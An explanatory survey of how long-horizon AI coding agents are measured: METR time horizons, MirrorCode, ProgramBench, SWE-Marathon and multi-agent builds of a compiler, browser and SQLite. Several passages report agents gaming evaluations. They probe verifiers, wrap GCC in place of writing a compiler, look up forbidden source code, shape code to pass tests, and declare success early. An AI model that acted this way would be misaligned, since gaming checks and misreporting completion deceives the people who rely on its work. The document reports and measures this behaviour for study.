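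The longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, because they rank as the longest partly through overestimation, and this makes the best models' horizons too long. METR tried to measure the effect by adding extra random errors to the task lengths, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a suite with no errors. This suggested that the best models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. As a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This shortened recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some models still had horizons above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few very long tasks can't explain these long horizons.

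Ignoring people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish it, but METR's average includes only those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking the failures into account lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that the confidence intervals should be 14% wider, because METR treats each task's human time as exact. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

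The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor *c*, each horizon *h* becomes *ch*. Since log(*ch*) = log *c* + log *h*, every point on METR's chart moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope of the line stays the same.

The doubling time would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. The public data isn't enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the missing information.

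### How much depends on the tasks and the curve?

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of the human times and the statistics. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so a handful can change a model's horizon substantially. The clearest example is Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the suite. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%.

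Nearly all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR believes the high scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in general. It concludes that a few tasks can have a large effect.

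The growth rate also depends on the benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were guesses about how long someone familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these guesses are too low for the easy tasks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

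The 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this strictly improved the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve leaves almost no room for failures on very easy tasks, so even a few of them make the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Some of the other reasonable curves METR tried gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter for recent models.

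Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fit slightly too flat. Removing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The error affects the January estimates in the table but not the figure for Opus 4.6. In response to these problems, METR says that most reasonable alternatives give somewhat shorter horizons, but nearly all of them stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

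Two statisticians at UC Berkeley went further and questioned whether difficulty rises steadily with task length at all. METR's curve assumes that doubling a task's length always reduces an agent's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. They used

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*),

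where α is the model's ability and *f* is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. The same *f* applies to every model, so it shows how human time translates into difficulty for AI in general. METR's approach corresponds to a straight line.

The spline is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

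To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. The spline beat METR's best version of the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. So the analysis mostly changes how to read the early part of the chart and does not challenge the exponential trend.

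Nguyen and Fithian also found that their models' ability scores, when rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability in software tasks even where its hours and minutes are not quite right. But there is no natural unit of ability to replace them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, exponential growth in task length does not necessarily mean exponential growth in what AI models can do.

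### Measuring even longer tasks

Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in version 1.1. If the spline flattens again, a small improvement in the models could lengthen horizons sharply, whereas if it steepens, horizons could stall even as the models improve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating their analysis whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks, as METR's has now done.

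Building those tasks is expensive. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. Many of those attempts would probably fail, and METR's method needs successful ones.

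Cotra doubts that measuring agents by the length of task they can complete works for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But with a month of software work, a team can write a design document, divide the project into parts and work on them at the same time. Most projects that would take one person many months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on a project of any size, provided that other agents can divide up the work and keep good records.

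Cotra expects splitting long projects into shorter tasks to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. A task would then count as long only if extra people could not speed it up.

Agents can also complete longer tasks when the instructions are more detailed. METR's tasks are clear, but they don't specify every behaviour of the finished program. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the 12-hour horizon of the best model at the time, and attributes the difference to the projects' exceptionally precise specifications.

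## How large a program can one agent write alone?

An existing program is about the most precise specification an agent can get, because the agent can run it and see exactly what it does. In two benchmarks from 2026, an agent gets a finished program without its source code as the specification and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The agent works alone, whereas many agents worked together on the web browser and the C compiler.

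### MirrorCode

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must recreate one of 25 command-line programs, which include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent can run the original program with any input but cannot read its code or use the internet. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests, which it can run on its own code at any time. To solve a task, the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of that program's hundreds or thousands of tests.

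An agent that saw every test could write a table of inputs and expected outputs instead of a working program. Epoch AI therefore hides 34% of the tests on average. It also grades the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't pass by secretly calling the original. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

The best-documented example is gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, which are branching diagrams of how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. By that estimate, the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast and cost $0.37 to $3.14 for each hour of human work it replaced.

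The new gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test covers a rarely used command that changes date annotations, so the task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule. Even the lowest estimate of the time a human would need is about three times METR's highest 50% time horizon of 27 hours. The two figures are compatible, because one near-perfect result is weak evidence of how often agents succeed on projects of that size, and gotree came with an unusually exact specification.

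Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human involved. That is about $6 an hour, compared with $18 an hour for the gotree run, so the agent may have spent much of its time waiting for programs to finish. The task was one of the largest in the benchmark. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model fully solved any program in the largest of MirrorCode's three size categories, so this run probably didn't fully solve its task either.

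When the full benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

More programs count as solved if one perfect run by any model is enough. The benchmark's paper, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), found at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% for four more. No run reached 99% on the other four. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

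The paper also lists pkl, Apple's configuration language, among the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt. At 61,000 lines, pkl is much larger than gotree. The listing is consistent with The Decoder's report only if the new pkl was nearly perfect, like gotree, or if pkl belongs to a smaller size category. In an April announcement quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Epoch AI had predicted that Opus 4.6 would plausibly solve pkl with a larger token budget, since it was still making progress when it ran out.

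Line counts are only a rough guide to the size of these tasks. One MirrorCode program is listed at 87,000 lines, but it selects and reorders columns in a data file, which takes far fewer. The count apparently covers the whole toolkit that the program comes from.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder version of the benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with those from June. The harder version leaves out the small programs, and agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which has much less public code to learn from. Agents get three attempts at each task, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, 10 billion tokens would cost $2,000.

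### Why ProgramBench started at zero

A month before MirrorCode's full release, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026), by researchers at Meta and in academia, reported a very different result on almost the same task. Nine models tried to rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, and none solved any of them. The best model, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

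The main reason is probably that MirrorCode gives the agent more feedback. The agent can run about two thirds of the tests and see which ones fail, whereas in ProgramBench it sees none of the tests. It can still run the original program in ProgramBench, but it has to think of the right inputs to try.

Both benchmarks require a perfect score, which is much harder to reach without seeing the tests. Suppose a program has 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, and the agent's version passes each one independently with probability *q*. The probability of passing them all is *q*^770, which is 0.04% if *q* is 99%, 46% if *q* is 99.9%, and 93% if *q* is 99.99%. Real tests are not independent, since a single bug often causes many failures, but a program can be almost right and still have very little chance of a perfect score.

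The agents also did much less work. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. The GPT-5.4 agent called its model only 16 times per program and typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step. Each run had a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its work before reaching either. A higher limit would therefore have made little difference on its own. The agents stopped because they had no failing tests showing that the work was unfinished.

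Some of the tests may also have been unfair. Yang and colleagues used agents to write them, then audited all 200 tasks and found no test that relied on an undocumented option. A separate audit, described in Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, found duplicated tests, faulty environments and problems with fairness. Vetto has an interest in finding such faults because it offers its own 50 tasks as a more reliable alternative. A single impossible test makes a program unsolvable, but impossible tests can't explain why every model initially failed on all 200 programs, because newer models have solved dozens of them.

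About a week after the release, Yang discussed the first success, a program solved by a GPT model, in an interview with Snorkel AI. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives results as of 19 November, using the same harness and limits as the original study. The table shows the five models that passed the most tests on average. The results did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Programs solved, of 200 | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed | Cost per program |
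|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% | $46.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% | $42.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% | $11.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% | $2.87 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% | $17.66 |

The best models now pass at least 95% of the tests on almost two thirds of the programs, up from 3% in May. They differ much more in how many programs they solve completely than in how many tests they pass. GPT-6.1 Sol passes nearly as many tests as Fable 5.2 at a sixteenth of the cost. Its programs may be good enough for someone who can fix the remaining faults, but Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can be a sign of a fundamental flaw.

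All of these models except GPT-6.1 Sol cost at least three times as much per program as Opus 4.7 did in May. Spending alone does not explain their success, since Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of the programs for less money than Claude Opus 5, which solved 3% at $60.29 per program.

### Are the agents remembering the code?

The original programs in both benchmarks are open source, so the models have probably seen some of their code in training. This problem, called contamination, could make agents look better at designing software than they are.

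Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it helped. It keeps three of the 25 programs private, which prevents developers from training on those tasks, although the original code may still be public.

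Yang and colleagues had the agents write in a different programming language from the original. An agent that was reproducing memorized code should do worse after this change. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did do worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the others hardly changed. The test is not decisive, because a model that remembers how a program works can still translate it into another language.

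The agents' solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. These differences make word-for-word copying unlikely in most cases.

Press (2026), a co-author of ProgramBench, argues that a model that had memorised the answers would not have scored close to zero at first. The low scores are good evidence that the early models could not recall whole programs, but weaker evidence about later models, which developers could have trained on ProgramBench's public tasks. Vetto adds that a model that has seen a program's code may not be able to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to answer that B is A.

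Agents sometimes looked up the source code when they could. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with internet access for four models and still told them not to cheat. For three of the models, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for cheating, mostly because the agent had looked up the original code. These rates are approximate, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks.

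Models can also benefit from experience with similar code, even if they don't remember a particular program. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that many of MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with many examples in the training data and little overall architecture. The objection has some merit. Gotree's 16,000 lines average less than 400 per command, and an agent can write and test many of the commands separately. Rebuilding gotree may therefore be more like writing 40 small programs than designing one large one.

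### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of projects. Eight of its 20 tasks involve rewriting, reproducing or extending existing software, such as porting the server-management system Kubernetes from the language Go to Rust. Five more require working versions of products such as Slack and Excel, and the rest involve machine learning or optimisation. Each task would take a human an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

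Ordinary tests can check that a message reaches the server, but not whether someone could use the app. For the Slack task, another agent therefore opens the finished app in a browser, creates channels and posts messages. The final score is the lower of this agent's score and the score from the ordinary tests.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task and 1,300 runs in all. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, but the median was 7.6 million, because a few runs were extremely long, with the longest using 877 million. ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026) covers 1,400 runs averaging 31 million tokens. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, solved 26% of the tasks, while OpenAI's Codex solved 12%.

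Those scores probably understate what agents can do now. Opus 4.8 solves 1% of the programs in ProgramBench, while the best current models solve about 19%. The time limits of two to ten hours also held the agents back more than in ProgramBench. Among 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, 31% were timeouts.

Reward hacking was common. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a solution file or probing the verifier. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. Asked to write a C compiler in Rust, a Gemini agent submitted a Rust program that called GCC, an existing compiler. Its output matched the reference, so an ordinary test suite would have accepted much of it. SWE-Marathon detected this by recording which other programs the submission started.

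The checks stopped all 132 bypasses the researchers found, so none earned a point. The true number of bypasses may be higher, because the audit only detects cheating that leaves traces. ZenML's lower figure for attempted cheating, 12.8% of 1,400 runs, comes to about 179 runs, the same number as in the paper. The two figures agree if the extra 100 runs contained no attempts.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. With weaker checks, GPT-5.5 might have appeared to complete more projects by cheating than it completed honestly.

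### Game decompilation and the value of an exact reference

Outside benchmarks, hobbyists were using AI by October 2026 to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that could previously take a team of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reports that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that month that it was closing, and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

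In this kind of work, called decompilation, an agent can inspect the game's machine code, write source code that should produce it, compile that code and compare the result with the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this automatic check makes the work well suited to agents. Agents also have more information than in MirrorCode or ProgramBench, where they can run the original program but not look inside it.

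An agent copying an existing program can run the original to answer any question about how the copy should behave, and each mismatch shows it what to fix next. It also never has to decide whether a feature is worth having. Copying is harder in one respect, because the new program has to reproduce the original's bugs and odd formatting too. Most software projects have no original to compare with, and the person asking for the program often has only a rough idea of what it should do, so the agent has to make choices that no test can settle.

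A matching program can also be badly organised. In ProgramBench, agents tended to put most of their code in a few files and write fewer, longer functions than the human programmers had. The tests didn't measure this, but it could matter to anyone who later has to change the program. In each of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the agent receives a series of large requests and has to build each new feature on the code it wrote for the previous ones, so it has to deal with any bad organisation itself.

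## What happens when many agents work on one project?

Several agents working on one codebase can finish a project sooner, or attempt one that is too large for a single agent. Unlike separate attempts at the same task, their changes have to fit together. The harness or the agents themselves must divide up the work, keep two agents from doing the same job, merge the changes and check that the whole program still runs. Two projects from early 2026 organized their agents very differently. Sixteen agents without a leader wrote a C compiler, and a hierarchy of up to about 2,000 agents wrote a web browser.

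### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment to find the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 16 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust without internet access. They used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, so each line cost about 20 cents. It can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three families of processors.

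Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. A Ralph loop restarted the agent whenever a session ended. The agents shared their work through a central Git repository, following a simple procedure:

1. The agent claims a job by adding a text file to a folder called `current_tasks`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. This file is a lock. If two agents try to claim the same job, Git accepts only one claim and the other agent has to pick something else.
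2. The agent does the work in its own copy of the code.
3. It downloads the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the lock.

Agents often changed the same code at the same time, but they could usually resolve these conflicts themselves. They had no way to communicate except through the shared code, and no agent was in charge, so each one generally picked the most obvious next problem. Carlini gave some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

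Nobody supervised the agents, so they had to rely on the tests to work out what to do next, and Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The test program printed only a few lines, to save space in the agents' context, and wrote the details to a file. It also had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents, so together they covered many more of the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on new commits.

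### When every agent hits the same bug

The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as Redis or Lua, to compile.

Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide among agents because it is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

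Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let different agents find different bugs in different files. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

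Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for parallel computers, shows why this mattered so much. Suppose a fraction *s* of the work cannot be split and *n* agents share the rest equally. If one agent needs one unit of time, the team needs *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*, so the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If the share of the work that cannot be split, *s*, is 10%, 16 agents give a speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4. Even 2,000 agents would give just under 10. While all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug, *s* was effectively 100% and the speed-up was 1. Comparing with GCC helped by reducing *s*. Real teams do worse than the formula suggests, because it leaves out the time they spend merging changes and repeating each other's work.

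### What the compiler could not do

The compiler can build PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom, but it fails on some other projects. Starting Linux on an x86 processor requires a piece of 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for this step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs than the agents' compiler does. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing features, which suggested that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

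Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the code "a competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which compiler engineers had settled decades ago. The agents were filling in this design, which is probably one reason 16 of them could work without a leader.

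Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. He expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests, and says its bug reports seem to confirm this. He also found nothing new in the design and concluded that Claude had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust from its training data. He doesn't fault Claude for this, since he learned from GCC himself while building Clang. But the project is therefore much better evidence that agents can implement a known design together than that they can invent one.

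The agents also had more human help than "autonomous" might suggest. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a user of X who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel problem. Carlini's own account supports this. Although no human wrote the compiler's code, a human worked out the cause when all the agents got stuck.

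### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Cursor, the company behind the Cursor code editor, also began with locks and agents of equal status, but the approach failed there. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents used a shared file to claim tasks and see what the others were doing, and they had to lock the file before changing it. They held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got as much done as two or three and spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, 20 agents would achieve only this two- to threefold speedup if 30% to 47% of the work could not be split among them.

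Wilson Lin, the engineer who led the project, then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had been edited since that agent read it. This worked better, but no agent was responsible for the difficult parts of the project, so they all made small, safe changes and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Carlini's locks probably worked better for two reasons. Each task had its own lock file, so claiming one task did not block the others. The compiler also had a long list of failing tests to work through, whereas a browser has many large parts that somebody must first break down into tasks.

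Cursor solved this by giving agents different roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start subplanners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it and upload the result without coordinating with other agents. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether the project needs another cycle, which would start with fresh contexts. This worked better because planners were responsible for the whole project and workers could concentrate on a single task.

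Lin kept changing the design, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what went wrong with each version.

| Design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Agents waited for locks and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held everyone up, and plans could not change partway through |
| One lead agent that also planned, plus workers | The lead agent had too many jobs, stopped delegating and declared success too early |
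| Planners, subplanners and workers | Cursor kept this design |

In the final version, each worker has its own copy of the code and reports its result to its planner, along with any concerns or unexpected findings. Lin removed the judge because the agents were by then reasonably good at following instructions to completion. Lin also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for that one agent.

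Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused a similar bottleneck. A single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors because another agent usually fixed them soon. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up before release.

### Did the browser work?

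The agents wrote more than a million lines of browser code in about a week without human intervention. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Wilson Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, around 300 on each machine (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Commits peaked at about 1,000 an hour. Most did not conflict with each other because the planners had divided the work well.

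Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026, and critics quickly questioned whether it worked. The blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile it and got 34 errors, and reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had published no instructions for running the browser and no version known to work. Cursor had never claimed that the browser was finished, but embedding-shapes argued that the announcement gave that impression.

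Others objected to the claim that the agents had built it "from scratch". On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called nindalf pointed out that it relied on existing libraries to read HTML and CSS and to run JavaScript. Wilson Lin replied in another discussion there that the agents were also writing real systems of their own, including page layout, text handling and a JavaScript engine. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of the other parts themselves, and had begun removing many of the libraries. In the later account, Lin blamed instructions that had not specified which libraries were allowed. One agent had added an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for other agents to finish theirs.

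Lin also uploaded a newer version that fixed the build. Lin explained that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had when the announcement came out. This fits the decision to tolerate errors, though Cursor could have avoided much of the criticism by publishing a cleaned-up snapshot. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. Pages were legible and mostly correct, with glitches such as a huge plus icon near Google's search button. Willison took these as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

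The critics were therefore right about the published code, but the project did produce a browser that could display real pages. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

It is unclear whether Cursor's browser needed thousands of agents. Later that month, embedding-shapes built a basic browser in three days with a single Codex agent. It had 20,000 lines of code and used only the libraries that come with the operating system. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tested it on a personal blog and found that nearly everything was in the right place, though an image was missing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a skilled programmer was directing the agent and Cursor was attempting a much more complete browser. But it shows that the amount of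 code a team writes, even a million lines, doesn't measure how much it has achieved.

### Rebuilding SQLite with a better-organised team

In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor compared an improved system with its old one by having each write a version of the database SQLite in Rust. The agents worked from the 835-page manual, without the original program, its tests or the internet. They didn't know about the test suite used to grade them, which contains millions of queries. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old system passed 11% to 77%. The new system eventually passed all of it with every combination of models.

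The difference was most extreme with Grok 4.5. The old team made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but most were wasted. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, and 1,173 agents touched the same file. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In January, Lin had said that most commits in the browser project did not conflict, so a way of organising agents that works for one project can evidently fail on another.

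Cursor made several changes to prevent such collisions:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. Previously, two planners could unknowingly build the same component in different ways, and the old Grok team ended up with three separate SQL packages.
- When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.
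- When a file grows too large, the system blocks further changes until another agent has split it up.
- An agent may deliberately break shared code if the design needs to change. It leaves a comment explaining why, and agents whose code stops compiling find the comment and adapt.

Better organisation also produced much shorter programs. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the old and new teams both eventually passed every test, but the old team's program was 64,305 lines long and the new team's was 9,908.

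Using a cheaper model for the workers also saved a lot of money. A team using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Cursor compared only its own teams, so the experiment does not show whether a single agent could have done the job as well.

### One agent or several for the same money?

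Teams look less impressive in controlled comparisons. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested Codex with and without permission to use up to 20 subagents at once. The test used 30 tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, where the agent has to build a Python library from a written description alone. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed.

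| Model and benchmark | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents helped slightly in every case, but two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain from subagents came from a single program. At equal cost, a single agent did as well as a team or better. After spending $3 per ProgramBench task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6% of the tests, while the team still scored zero.

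Teams were not always faster either. On NL2Repo, the team was far ahead after five minutes, with 47.2% against 16.9%, because the tests check each part of the library separately. But the team had no early lead on ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program and nothing passes until someone has connected the parts.

Subagents were more useful on hard ProgramBench tasks. On 16 of these, they added 8.8 points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because a single agent stopped as soon as its own limited checks passed. A one-sentence instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code added 6.7 points to the single agent's score. It raised the cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised it by 275%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which already works for longer before stopping, the instruction did not help and subagents added only 2.8 points. Lyu and colleagues conclude that better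 models need subagents less, but on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain from subagents rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

They also made agents keep working on three hard programs until a time limit ran out, which was up to 20 hours for a single agent. On a tool for displaying differences between files, the GPT-5.6 Sol team finished 16.2 points ahead of the single agent, and it was clearly ahead at equal cost too. The single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team divided its code into 22 files. On a compiler for the language Solidity, the team finished 20.4 points behind, partly because its main agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which every import line contains. The agent's 27 follow-up checks didn't catch this because they all used one-line programs. The two teams finished almost level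 on the third program, which compresses web style sheets.

Lin suspects that teams work well more because each agent's context stays small than because the agents work in parallel. The long runs offer some support for this. When a single agent's progress had slowed, restarting it with an empty context led to faster progress at first than letting it continue. For the same money, the restarted agent gained about as much as a team starting from the same code.

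Other comparisons suggest that the type of task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools and total computation equal. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's in financial analysis, which is easy to divide, to 70% worse in planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because the paper's statistical model explains only just over a third of the variation in results.

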